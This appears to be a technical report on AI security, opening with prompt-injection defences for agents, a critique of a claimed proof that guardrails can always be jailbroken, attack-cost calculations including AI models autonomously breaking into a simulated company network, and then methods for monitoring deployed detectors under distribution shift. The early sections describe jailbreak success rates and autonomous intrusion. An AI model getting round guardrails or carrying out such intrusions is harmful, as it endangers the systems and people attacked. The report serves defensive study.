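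Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, which checks every action an agent tries to take against fixed rules about permitted tools. It cut the success rate of AgentDojo's fixed attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack written with Progent in mind succeeded no more often, at 2.6%. They compare this approach to the lasting solution for SQL injection, in which attackers type database commands into a web form. Programmers solved that problem by keeping commands and data apart rather than by getting better at recognising malicious text. The Progent test was small, with one weak model and one handwritten attack, and Narisetty and colleagues say it doesn't establish that such defences are harder to break.

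### Can a fixed defence ever be final?

Vassilev (2026), a scientist at NIST, argues that it cannot. The article, *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, appeared in the May–June issue of *IEEE Security & Privacy*, and a preprint (Vassilev, 2025) contains the full proof. The proof adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which states that any consistent, finite set of rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Vassilev uses the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's 1974 version, which concerns the length of computer programs.

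The proof imagines a checker that examines a statement and a proposed proof, and accepts only if the proof is valid. It then goes as follows:

1. Take the set of all prompts that a policy blocks. This set is infinite, because adding harmless text to a blocked prompt gives a longer one that the policy should also block.
2. Choose a number n. For a blocked prompt x, consider the statement "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits".
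3. This statement is true for infinitely many blocked prompts. There are only finitely many programs of n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt.
4. Write a search program that goes through the blocked prompts and all possible proofs in order of length. It stops at the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof of the statement, and outputs that prompt.
5. The search program is short. It has to contain the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits, and the rest of its code has a fixed length. If n is a million and the rest takes 50,000 bits, the whole program has about 50,020 bits.
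6. If the search ever stopped, a program of about 50,020 bits would have output a prompt that supposedly needs more than a million. That is a contradiction, so the search never stops.

The checker can therefore never confirm some true statements about blocked prompts. Vassilev concludes that, whatever the policy, some adversarial prompts will evade it and jailbreak the system.

That conclusion does not follow from the proof. The unprovable statement is about the length of the shortest program that outputs a prompt, which measures how far the text can be compressed. A filter can block the prompt without knowing this length. The prompts in the proof also all come from the set that the policy blocks, so the proof never produces one that gets through.

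A filter that blocks every prompt shows the gap in the proof. It is a finite rule with an infinite set of blocked prompts, and all six steps apply to it, yet no attack succeeds against it. The filter is useless, but the proof doesn't require the system to answer harmless prompts. A theorem about useful guardrails would have to include that requirement, and then show that no program can separate harmful prompts from harmless ones without mistakes.

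Vassilev offers a second version of the proof, with two cases, for real models, which accept prompts only up to a maximum length. In the first case, programs of n bits or fewer can output every blocked prompt, so the statement in step 2 is false for all of them. The checker doesn't accept it, and Vassilev counts this as satisfying the theorem, although a checker that rejects a false statement is working properly. The second case repeats the original argument and leaves the same gap. A maximum length also makes the number of prompts finite, so a complete list of the harmful ones could exist in principle. Vassilev rightly points out that no organisation could check them all, but that is a limit on resources.

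The article makes a better argument outside the proof. Human language is ambiguous, people can phrase the same harmful request in countless ways, and attackers have kept finding new ones. This is good reason to expect a fixed set of guardrails on a general-purpose model to fail, and the adaptive tests support that expectation.

In a news release of 9 June 2026, NIST repeated the stronger claim that there will always be a prompt that makes an AI system disregard its rules. It therefore advised organisations to keep red teams, groups who attack the system on its owner's behalf, constantly at work; to keep updating the guardrails against the prompts those teams find; and to limit the damage a successful attack can do and prepare to recover quickly. This advice is sound whether or not a perfect defence is mathematically possible, because a defence that fell to 46 queries in a test needs all three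 measures.

### What a finite rulebook can guarantee

Another theorem, in Pérez-Acle's *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026), concerns an AI assistant that writes programs and a gatekeeper that reads each one before it runs. The programs must never perform some forbidden operation, which the paper calls opening the safe. Under its rulebook, the gatekeeper may certify a program only on evidence that a machine can check in finite time.

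If a program opens the safe, the gatekeeper can prove it by running the program until the safe opens. Proving that a program will never open the safe is harder. A program might first run some other computation and open the safe only if that computation finishes. The safe then stays closed if and only if the computation runs forever, and Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no general procedure can determine whether every given computation will finish.

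A rulebook that never certifies an unsafe program must fail to certify some safe ones. Pérez-Acle shows how to build an example for any such rulebook. The program searches for evidence that would certify it under the rulebook, and opens the safe if it finds any. If such evidence existed, the program would be unsafe, so the rulebook can't certify it. The program therefore searches forever without opening the safe, which makes it safe but uncertified.

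The unavoidable error is thus refusing something harmless, whereas Vassilev concludes that something harmful must get in. Pérez-Acle proves that a gatekeeper can keep out every forbidden program and still admit every program it must, provided that a checkable list exists which contains all the required programs and no forbidden ones. Some operating systems already work this way with eBPF, a system for adding small programs to the kernel, their core. A verifier admits only the programs it can prove safe.

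A strict gatekeeper also rejects some safe programs, and Pérez-Acle measured how many using very small model programs. The simplest list, which admits only programs that contain no forbidden operation, accepted 71.9% of the safe programs with three internal states and 47.3% of those with five. With a time limit, the gatekeeper can in theory avoid rejecting safe programs by running each program for the full period, but no checker that is always right can be much faster than that on every program.

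Difficult cases rarely arise by chance. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs and set aside those that the methods could not classify as safe or unsafe. Running the rest for 128 steps caught every unsafe one. But an attacker who knew the length of the test could write a program that waits until step 129 to do anything unsafe. Tests on fixed attacks can miss adaptive attacks in the same way.

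The theorem applies only partly to language models, because it assumes that the forbidden event has an exact definition, and "dangerous advice" has none. Even exact rules can miss harm that comes from a combination of actions. Kurakin and colleagues cite the example of listing the files in a folder, encrypting them and deleting the originals. Each step is routine maintenance, but together they can amount to a ransomware attack. Strict rules work best where a developer can name the forbidden action precisely, and the successes of Progent and the output filter fit that pattern.

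### What an attack costs

A defence that can be broken may still be good enough if breaking it costs more than the attacker would gain. Vassilev, in the NIST release, describes the aim as a new economic equilibrium in which attacks become prohibitively expensive. If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, an attacker pays c/p on average for one success, and a profit-seeking attacker will attack only if a success is worth more than that. A success costs $50 on average if each attempt costs 50 cents and has a 1% chance of succeeding. Cutting the success rate to 0.1% raises that cost to $500, which would protect an account worth $200 but not a company's payroll.

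The calculation has to include everything the attacker can do with a successful method. NIST notes that a weakness found in one company's system often exists in others, where someone soon exploits it. If the $500 attack works on 10,000 customers of the same product and brings in one dollar from each, it earns $10,000. Some attackers, such as intelligence agencies, may also pay far more than an attack is commercially worth, and stop only when the cost exceeds their resources.

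Recent measurements suggest that attacks on computer networks are coming to require very little human effort. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, tested AI models on a simulated company network called Zero Energy, which had strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). Two OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

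Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. The fastest run cost about $50. The network had taken five months to design, build and secure.

These prices are lower than a real attacker would pay, partly because the AI Security Institute had disabled the models' own safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the models a head start. The institute has similarly warned that its test networks lack active defenders and any penalty for setting off alarms.

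Active defenders would raise the cost of a successful break-in, but they would have to be very effective to make it unprofitable. Suppose a break-in is worth $10,000 to a criminal and each attempt costs $168, whether or not it succeeds. If defenders stop nine attempts in ten, each success costs $1,680 on average, and the criminal still makes money. Defenders would have to stop more than 98% of attempts to remove the profit. This calculation leaves out the risk of arrest and the difficulty of getting a capable model without safeguards, which may well matter more to the criminal than the cost of running the model.

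Zero Energy tested attacks on a network, but a model's guardrails also get weaker when attackers have better models. Kurakin and colleagues ran their swarm on four generations of Gemini, each time against Gemini 4 Argon with a limit of 150 queries. With the three older generations, the swarm broke at most one scenario in 100. With Gemini 4 Argon, it broke 13, although the defence had not changed. A team therefore has to repeat its adaptive test whenever a stronger model becomes available to attackers, even if its own system has not changed.

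## Monitoring for harmful change without labels

A team that runs a detector usually learns late, or never, whether the detector was right. Antivirus verdicts on a new file take about a year to settle. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes similar delays elsewhere. A bank may learn of a fraud only from a later chargeback, and of a bad loan only months after lending the money. The labels that arrive quickly are a skewed sample. Analysts investigate the files the detector flags, so the company soon knows how many alerts were false, but the malware the detector missed is among the roughly 9,000 files a month that nobody checks.

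Without labels, engineers compare the model's current inputs and outputs with those from a period when it worked well. Leest and colleagues warn that differences between the two correlate only weakly with actual losses in performance.

### Three ways to compare two periods

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares one number at a time, such as the detector's score, between a reference period and a new one. For every possible score, it computes the share of files at or below that score in each period. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two shares. If 80% of the reference files but only 70% of the new ones score 30 or below, and the gap is no wider at any other score, the statistic is 0.10.

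Whether a gap of 0.10 is larger than chance would explain depends on the number of files. At the 5% level, the limit is roughly 1.36 × √(1/n + 1/m) for samples of n and m files, which is 0.19 for two samples of 100 and 0.019 for two samples of 10,000. The same gap could therefore go undetected at a small clinic and trigger an alarm at a large company. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* found this dependence on sample size in tests that included chest X-rays from before and after COVID-19 emerged.

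The population stability index, or PSI, comes from credit scoring. It sorts cases into groups and compares the share in each group. *Adversarial Evasion in Non-Stationary Malware Detection* (Acharya and Zhang, 2026) gives the formula, with r for the reference share of a group and c for the current share:

PSI = Σ (c − r) × ln(c / r), summed over the groups

Suppose the share of files that the detector flags rises from 10% to 20%. There are two groups, flagged and not flagged:

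PSI = (0.20 − 0.10) × ln(0.20/0.10) + (0.80 − 0.90) × ln(0.80/0.90) = 0.069 + 0.012 = 0.08

The usual rule is that a PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 means a small change, and above 0.25 means a substantial change. The company's analysts would have twice as many alerts to investigate, yet the PSI would still be below 0.1.

*A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) reports that these fixed levels have been criticized because they don't depend on the sample size or the number of groups. With ten equal groups and two samples of 100 cases from an unchanged population, chance alone produces an average PSI of about 0.18. With samples of 10,000, the average is 0.002. A PSI of 0.08 can therefore be noise with the smaller samples but very strong evidence of change with the larger ones.

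Both measures are usually applied to one feature at a time, so they can miss a change in how features combine. Suppose that in the reference period half the files are packed, and only the unpacked files have a publisher's digital signature. In the new period, half the files are still packed, but only the packed files are signed. The share of packed files and the share of signed files are both one half in each period, so testing each feature separately would detect no change.

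Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, can detect this change because it compares whole files. It needs a kernel, a function that scores how similar two files are. *A fast and effective kernel two-sample test for large-scale data* (2021) gives the formula in terms of average similarities:

MMD² = (similarity within the old sample) + (similarity within the new sample) − 2 × (similarity between the samples)

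Let the similarity be 1 if two files match on both features and 0 otherwise. Two files from the same period match half the time, and files from different periods never do, so MMD² = 0.5 + 0.5 − 0 = 1. It would be 0 if nothing had changed. Real systems often use a Gaussian kernel, in which similarity falls smoothly with distance, and set its scale to the median distance between cases. The test in *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026) finds a difference when the estimated MMD exceeds a critical value. An analyst can find that value by shuffling the files between the two periods many times and recalculating the MMD each time.

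### False alarms from testing every feature

A team that tests 20 features a day at the 5% level will get about one false alarm a day on average. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one on any given day is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

Real features tend to move together, which changes the exact figure but doesn't solve the problem. The standard correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each feature gets 0.25% and the daily chance of at least one false alarm falls to about 5%. But the team tests every day, so over 30 days that chance is back up to 78%.

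The correction also makes the team miss more changes, because each feature now has to shift further before a test flags it. The team can test fewer features, test less often, or use a method that accounts for repeated testing from the start.

### Harmless shifts and harmful ones

Even when an alarm correctly detects a shift in a model's inputs, the shift may not make the model less accurate. In *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring*, Cao (2026) used census data to test a model that predicts people's income. The average inputs from Washington, DC, and from South Dakota were about equally far from those of California, the reference population, so an alarm based on the size of the shift would have treated the two places alike. But the model's error rate, 17.1% in California, fell to 14.9% in Washington and rose to 27.8% in South Dakota.

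The opposite failure occurs when the inputs stay the same but the correct answers change, as in the earlier example where packing stopped being a clue. No test on the inputs alone can detect this change, however many files it uses.

An apparent shift may also come from a fault in the company's own software. Leest and colleagues give the example of a music service that predicts which subscribers will leave. If subscribers really listen less, more of them are likely to cancel. But a mismatch between two databases can also set some subscribers' listening counts to zero, which looks like the same drop even though nobody has changed their habits. A real drop may mean the model needs retraining, while a false one means somebody has to repair the database. Retraining on the false zeros would teach the model that active subscribers are inactive.

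### What unlabelled data cannot show

Estimating the error rate itself from unlabelled data would be more useful. Several methods do this, and each depends on an assumption about what kind of shift has occurred.

A crude detector that flags every packed file shows why. Suppose the number of packed files rises from the training month's 2,500 to 3,000 out of 10,000, and no labels are available. All of the following are consistent with that observation:

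| What happened | False alarms | Malware missed | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training month, for comparison | 1,800 | 300 | 21.0% |
| Covariate shift: packed files are as likely to be malicious as before | 2,160 | 280 | 24.4% |
| Label shift: the volume of malware has doubled | 1,600 | 600 | 22.0% |
| All packed files are now malicious and all others benign | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| All packed files are now benign and all others malicious | 3,000 | 7,000 | 100% |

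The last two rows are absurd as forecasts but consistent with the unlabelled files. It also matters which of the two ordinary explanations is correct, because the number of missed malicious files is 280 under one and 600 under the other.

Suppose we know all the old data, including the labels, and all the new inputs. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that, in general, we can work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new data only if our assumptions about the shift leave exactly one possibility for the new P(y | x), the relation between inputs and answers. So no method works for every kind of shift. A method that is right under covariate shift will be wrong under label shift, as in the table.

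Collecting more unlabelled data does not help. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for models that return a set of candidate answers. Without a labelled sample of the new data, no method can find efficient sets that are reliable for every class under every possible shift, even with unlimited unlabelled data. To be reliable, the sets have to include extra answers.

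These proofs concern the worst case, and estimates can still be good when the assumption holds. Garg and colleagues proposed a method that estimates the error rate from the model's confidence. If the model is wrong on 2% of old cases, the method finds the confidence level below which 2% of those cases fall. If 5% of new cases fall below that level, it estimates a 5% error rate. On a range of image and text datasets, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. The method would fail on a new malware family that the detector confidently labels benign, and Android detectors tend to label unfamiliar apps benign.

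Leest and colleagues used the music-service example to measure how a wrong assumption about what has changed affects estimates of the model's F1. Importance weighting gives more weight to old labelled cases that resemble the new ones, which is correct if only the mix of subscribers has changed. Optimal transport pairs new cases with old ones and keeps the old labels, which suits a fault in recording the data. The figures are average errors in estimating F1, and the first column gives the error if the team assumes that F1 has not changed.

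| What changed | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscribers' behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Database fault | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

When both changes occurred together, each method did worse than assuming no change. Leest and colleagues therefore propose reproducing the known faults in old labelled data and measuring their effect there. This works only for faults that the company's own systems record.

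### D3M: monitoring disagreement

Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring (D3M) is designed to raise an alarm only when a shift in the data makes the model worse. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method, which relies on the fact that many different models can fit the same training data. These models agree on familiar cases because the training data constrains their answers. If they start to disagree on new cases, the deployed model's answers to those cases are partly arbitrary and more likely to be wrong.

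The method has three steps:

1. Train. The developer trains a neural network whose last layer produces a probability distribution over its outputs instead of a single set. The average gives the model's normal prediction, and random draws from the distribution give alternative predictions.
2. Calibrate. The developer takes a small sample of held-out cases from the same source as the training data and draws 5,000 sets of alternative predictions. For each set, D3M calculates the share of cases on which it disagrees with the normal prediction, and keeps the largest share. Repeating this on 1,000 samples shows how much disagreement to expect when nothing has changed.
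3. Deploy. D3M calculates the same maximum for a sample of new cases. At the 10% level, it raises an alarm if the result falls in the top tenth of the calibration values.

Suppose the largest disagreement is below 12% in nine out of ten calibration samples. A new sample with 15% disagreement would raise an alarm. Neither calibration nor deployment needs labels, and the monitor does not need the original training data once it is running. This is useful in hospitals, where privacy rules may forbid keeping patient records for monitoring.

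Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three datasets in which the model was known to get worse. For the heart disease test, they trained the model on data from patients in Cleveland and Hungary and took the new cases from Switzerland and Long Beach. The image test used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and a newer set collected to resemble it. The pathology test used slides of lymph node tissue from different hospitals. The table gives the share of deteriorated samples that D3M flagged, with standard deviations over ten runs.

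| Cases in the sample | Heart disease | Images | Pathology slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38% ± 19 | 40% ± 10 | 89% ± 20 |
| 20 | 25% ± 28 | 45% ± 10 | 93% ± 5 |
| 50 | 69% ± 33 | 74% ± 12 | 99% ± 2 |
| 100 | 93% ± 10 | 91% ± 11 | 100% ± 0 |
| 200 | 99% ± 1 | 99% ± 1 | 100% ± 0 |

D3M was almost always right with 200 cases, but with 10 or 20 it was unreliable on two of the three datasets. Other methods sometimes did better. A classifier trained to tell old cases from new ones flagged 98% of the samples of 50 heart patients, while D3M flagged 69%. But the classifier flagged only 4% of the samples of 50 images, so it would be a poor general choice. Detectron, an older disagreement method, was more consistent, but it needs the training data and has to train more models during monitoring.

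The hospital test was closer to real use. It covered more than 200,000 patients in seven hospitals, and the model predicted who would die within 14 days. Nguyen and colleagues trained it on data from before 2018 and ran it on each half-year through 2021. Its performance hardly fell, and D3M rarely raised an alarm. They then trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52, whose death rate was 0.8%, and gradually mixed in patients over 85, whose death rate was 7.8%. Performance fell clearly, and D3M and all the other methods detected the change.

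Several of these figures are probably better than a new user could expect. Nguyen and colleagues chose the settings for each dataset and sample size partly by how well D3M detected the known deterioration. A team that hasn't yet seen a failure has no such examples to tune on. The researchers also counted only runs in which D3M's false-alarm rate on held-out data was below 10%, and repeated the process until they had ten. A user can apply the same check before release, but may have to try several calibrations before one passes.

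D3M's larger limitation is that its guarantees assume the rule linking inputs to correct answers stays the same. When packing stops being a sign of malware, for example, the files look the same as before, so the alternative predictions disagree no more than before. Even if the rule stays the same, D3M can miss deterioration when the original model was poor, because the alternative predictions already disagree on ordinary cases. Nguyen and colleagues prove that D3M may then detect deterioration hardly more often than it raises false alarms.

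### Monitoring the error rate with a few labels

With labels, a team doesn't need to guess what kind of shift has occurred, but if it checks a growing sample every day, it will eventually see a bad run by chance. Sequential risk monitoring, which Podkopaev and Ramdas introduced in 2022, accounts for these repeated checks. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to use unlabelled cases as well.

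The monitor first estimates the model's normal error rate from labelled cases collected before release, and adds a margin for sampling error. After release, it tracks the running error rate, which is the average from the start of monitoring to the present, and subtracts a margin. It raises an alarm when

lower bound on the running error > upper bound on the normal error + tolerance

If the normal error is at most 2.5% and the company tolerates one extra percentage point, the alarm sounds once the lower bound rises above 3.5%. The margin is wide enough that, with a stated probability, the lower bound holds at every check, so the team can check as often as it likes without raising the chance of a false alarm.

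With few labels the margin is wide and the alarm comes late. Zhang and colleagues narrow it by having a second model label the remaining cases. That model makes mistakes, so they use the true labels to measure its bias and correct for it:

estimated error = predicted error on unlabelled cases + (true error on labelled cases − predicted error on the same cases)

Suppose the company labels 200 files and leaves 9,800 unlabelled. The second model disagrees with the detector on 3% of the unlabelled files and 3.5% of the labelled ones, but the detector was actually wrong on 5% of the labelled ones. The detector's estimated error rate is 3% + (5% − 3.5%) = 4.5%. A poor second model makes this estimate noisier but doesn't bias it. The full method also multiplies the 3% and the 3.5% by a weight, which it adjusts from recent data to rely less on an inaccurate second model.

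The monitor is guaranteed to keep the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a level set in advance. Zhang and colleagues used 25% in most of their experiments, which is high for a single test but covers the monitor's whole life. They call the guarantee assumption-free because it holds for any kind of shift and any second model, but it still requires the labelled cases to be a random sample of each period's cases, with correct labels. Labels taken only from files the detector flagged would not meet this requirement.

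The experiments supplied one labelled and 15 unlabelled cases at each step. In an image task with gradually increasing noise, the true error passed the limit at step 600. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 760, and the version that used only labels at about step 800. A monitor that used no labels never raised an alarm. In a second task, a small language model answered questions that became harder from step 200, and its error passed the limit at step 280. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 500, and the labels-only version at about step 530.

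The unlabelled cases shortened the delay by 20% in the first task and 12% in the second. The gain is modest, and the model still handled about 2,560 images between crossing the limit and the alarm. A better second model shortens the delay further. On the question-answering task, the alarm came on average at step 509 when a small model supplied the extra labels and at step 450 when GPT-4.1 did.

A running average also responds slowly after a long period of low error. If the limit is 3% and the error jumps to 5% after a year at 2%, the average since the start takes six months to pass the limit, even when the error is known exactly. Zhang and colleagues designed the method for persistent degradation. A team that needs a faster response can restart the monitor regularly, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm.

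### Using the inputs to decide when to label

Cao proposes a way to combine the two kinds of evidence. When the inputs change, the monitor requests more labels. Only those labels can trigger an alarm, because the change in inputs may be harmless.

The benefit is a shorter wait. If the company labels one file in every 100 at fixed intervals and the detector fails just after a label, 99 more files pass before the next one. Cao proves that no rule that schedules labels from past labels alone can avoid a worst-case wait of this size. At a labelling rate b, the delay is at least about

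log A / h + 1/b

The first term is the number of files needed to gather enough evidence even if experts label every one. The second is the wait, which is 100 files at a rate of 1%. A sets how strict the monitor is about false alarms, and h measures how far the new error rate is from the limit. With A at 100,000, the chance of a false alarm in the first 10,000 files is at most 10%. Small deteriorations take far longer to confirm than large ones. With the same A and a limit of 5%, the first term is about 80 files if the error rises to 20%, but about 560 if it rises only to 10%.

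Cao's trigger can remove most of the delay in detecting a harmful change that also shifts the inputs. Some harmful changes don't shift the inputs, so the trigger needs a regular labelling schedule as a fallback. Harmless input shifts can also make it expensive. In the experiments, it requested almost every label after such shifts, because the budget had been set for normal conditions. A company that uses the trigger should cap the number of extra labels and expect slower detection after reaching the cap.

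### A monitoring plan

For the company with 10,000 files a month, a workable plan might look like this:

1. Choose about 20 signals. They should include the share of files flagged, the distribution of scores, the most important input features, and the number of missing or zero values, which often reveals a broken database. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment*, a study of 143,049 patients in seven Toronto hospitals, found shifts caused by changes in demographics, admission sources and laboratory tests, so a hospital would track those. Add one measure that looks at features together, such as MMD or D3M's disagreement rate. Some teams also monitor feature attributions.
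2. Check important groups separately. *TRIAGE*, a guide to assessing clinical AI, warns that stable totals can hide a change within a vulnerable group. For the company, the groups might be offices or file types.
3. Use two window lengths. A week's 2,300 or so files will show a sudden change, and a quarter's files a gradual one. Compare both with a fixed reference period, because a comparison with the previous week can miss a change that is small every week.
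4. Set alarm levels from the company's own history. Twenty signals checked weekly make 1,040 tests a year, so a level of about 0.1% per test gives one false alarm a year on average. Run the tests on past months in which the detector worked well, to see whether the real number is close to that. For small changes that persist, use a cumulative sum chart, which adds up each period's excess over the expected value and raises an alarm when the total passes a limit.
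5. Label a random sample of files that the detector did not flag, whether or not there has been an alarm. This is the only item in the plan that can reveal a change in the correct answers when the inputs look normal. An attacker can also try to leave the monitored statistics unchanged.
6. Name the person who responds to an alarm, and a deputy. That person first looks for a fault in the data pipeline, then orders extra labels. If the labels confirm that the error has passed the tolerance, the same person has the authority to switch to a backup and warn everyone who relies on the detector. A confirmed alarm can also start a decision about retraining. Keep a record of every alarm and what caused it.

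The team needs to calculate how many files to label. The detector normally misses 100 malicious files among about 9,000 that it doesn't flag, so a sample of 300 contains three or four on average. If the team raises an alarm at seven or more, it will have a false alarm in about one month in 20, but it will notice a doubling of missed files in only about half of the months. Pooling three months gives 900 labels and about ten missed files in normal conditions. An alarm at 16 or more is about as likely to be false and catches a doubling more than four times in five, but the team has to wait longer for it. The team should also count the time experts need to be sure about some files.

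Some detectors report a set of candidate answers. By Han and colleagues' formula, the team needs at least 42 labelled malicious files and 42 labelled benign ones to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the set includes the right answer at least 90% of the time for each class. If a class has fewer examples, the team can keep the guarantee only by including that class in every set. If 10% of files are malware, a purely random sample would need about 420 files to contain 42 malicious ones.

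There is little evidence yet on how well such plans work in daily use. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, which reviews earlier work on clinical monitoring, found many proposed methods, including cumulative sum charts, but only a few reports of systems in operation. Before relying on its own plan, a team can test it on data from a past period when the detector is known to have failed. The team can replay that data with the labels hidden and count the days until the named person would have received an alarm.

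## Using explanations to find out what changed

An alarm shows that a signal has changed but not why, and a database fault needs a different response from a change in malware. Feature attributions can help narrow down the cause by showing which features now raise or lower the detector's scores more than they used to.

### The explanation shift detector

Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation Shift*, describe a way to find such changes without labels:

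1. Set aside reference cases that the model did not train on.
2. Compute the attributions for every reference case and every new case, using the same model. Each case becomes a row of numbers, one per feature.
3. Mark the reference rows 0 and the new rows 1, and train a second, simple classifier to tell them apart.
4. Measure this classifier's AUC on rows it did not train on. The AUC is the chance that it gives a randomly chosen new case a higher score than a randomly chosen reference case, so 0.5 means it is guessing and 1 means it separates the two sets perfectly.
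5. If the AUC is clearly above 0.5, read the classifier's coefficients to see which features' attributions separate the two periods.

How far above 0.5 the AUC must be to indicate a difference between the two periods depends on the number of cases. If the periods don't differ, the AUC will fall between about 0.475 and 0.525 in 19 comparisons out of 20 with 1,000 test rows from each period. With 100 rows from each, the range is about 0.42 to 0.58.

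Mougan and colleagues used logistic regression as the second classifier because its coefficients are easy to read, but it mainly detects changes in the average attribution. If a feature used to move scores up or down by 5 points and now moves them up or down by 15, the average may still be zero and the AUC close to 0.5. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on that feature's attributions would detect the change.

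*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) places this check after the model makes its predictions but before anyone acts on them. Two free software packages, skshift and explanationspace, implement the methods.

### Two features that start to move together

In one experiment, a model had two features, each following a bell curve around zero, and the correct answer was their product plus a little noise. The features were independent in the reference data and had a correlation of 0.2 in the new data. Mougan and colleagues drew 50,000 cases from each dataset and ran Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests. Each test gives a p-value, which is the chance of seeing a gap at least as large as the observed one if nothing had changed.

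| What the test compared | p-value |
|---|---|
| Values of the first feature | 0.33 |
| Values of the second feature | 0.60 |
| Attributions of the first feature | 3.9 × 10⁻¹⁵³ |
| Attributions of the second feature | 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁴⁸ |

Each feature on its own looks the same as before, so the tests on single features detect no change. The attributions change because the model multiplies the two features. If their values are 2 and 1.5, the prediction is 3. Revealing either one first leaves the expected prediction at zero, because the other averages zero, and revealing the second adds all 3. Each feature's attribution is the average over both orders, which is 1.5, or half the product. Once the features are correlated, they have the same sign more often, so the share of positive products rises from 50% to about 56% and the average attribution rises from 0 to 0.1.

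The p-values are so small mainly because the samples are so large. A gap of six percentage points needs about 900 cases from each period to be significant at the usual 5% level. The result also depends on the model. In a purely additive model, such as the earlier file-scoring formula, the share for packing depends only on whether the file is packed, so a new correlation would not change the distribution of that share.

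Mougan and colleagues found that this shift also changes the model's predictions, and a test that looks at both features together, such as MMD, could detect it too. Attributions have the advantage of showing which features are responsible. When the researchers added a third, unrelated feature to the model and raised the correlation between the first two, the second classifier gave large coefficients to those two and one near zero to the third.

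### Harmless changes and hidden ones

Attributions also prevent some false alarms. In another experiment, Mougan and colleagues shifted a feature that was unrelated to the correct answer. A test on the inputs detected the change, but the attributions and predictions stayed the same. A feature that never affects the prediction has a Shapley value of zero, whatever its value. If the company's detector ignores the language of a file, opening an office in Brazil could trigger an alarm on the inputs without changing the attributions. The variant described earlier, which fills in missing features from correlated ones, may not have this benefit.

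Attributions can also change while the scores look normal. Suppose a model adds two features, one ranging from 0 to 1 and the other from 1 to 2. If the two swap ranges, the sums keep the same distribution, but the attributions for both features change. Similarly, if malware authors gave up packing and wrote into other programs' memory more often, the detector could still catch their files, but because of different features.

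In a test on real data, Mougan and colleagues trained a model on California census records from 2014 to predict whether a person's commute takes more than 20 minutes. They compared the model's attributions for California that year with those for each state and Puerto Rico in 2018. The AUC was lowest for California, where only the year differed, and highest for Puerto Rico, where the most important difference was citizenship status. The census has a separate citizenship code for people born in Puerto Rico and other US island territories, and few people in California have that code. The shift may therefore reflect how the census records birthplace, and it doesn't show that the model made more mistakes in Puerto Rico.

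### What attributions cannot show

Attributions depend only on the model and the inputs, so they don't change if the correct answers change while the inputs stay the same. In the earlier example of concept drift, packing would still add 15 points to the score of each packed file and take 5 from each unpacked one, even though packing was no longer a clue. The explanation shift detector would have an AUC of about 0.5. Mougan and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect such a change or predict a loss of accuracy.

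If the model makes more errors on labelled files while its attributions stay the same, this suggests that the correct answers have changed, or that the people or antivirus engines that supply the labels now judge files differently.

Averages over all files can also hide a change. In the earlier example of malware authors who cut back on packing, the average share for packing falls by 9 points among the malicious files but by only 0.9 points across all files. The company can examine the malware its analysts have confirmed separately, although this group leaves out any malware the detector missed.

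### Finding the change that caused the errors

Amazon and Google offer monitoring services that track attributions and treat a change as a sign that the model may be getting worse. Decker, Thon and colleagues (2024), in *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance*, argue that this can be misleading, because a model may cope well with a change in an important feature. Their alternative, explanatory performance estimation (XPE), estimates how much each feature's shift added to the model's error:

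1. Pair each new case with an old labelled case. Optimal transport chooses the pairs so that the total distance between partners is as small as possible.
2. Assume that the new case has the same label as its old partner.
3. Build mixed cases in which some features have their new values and the rest have the partner's old values. Calculate the model's error on each.
4. Compute Shapley values, treating the features as the players and the error as the payout.

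In one example, a malicious file is packed and makes 5 calls into other programs' memory, while the new file paired with it is unpacked and makes none. The detector scores files with the earlier formula, 5 + 20 × packed + 6 × calls, and flags those that score at least 30.

| Values used | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All old | 55 | Flagged |
| New packing, old calls | 35 | Flagged |
| Old packing, new calls | 25 | Missed |
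| All new | 5 | Missed |

Comparing attributions would point to both features, because packing's share falls by 20 points and the calls' share by 30. XPE attributes the whole error to the calls, because the detector would still have caught the file if only the packing had changed.

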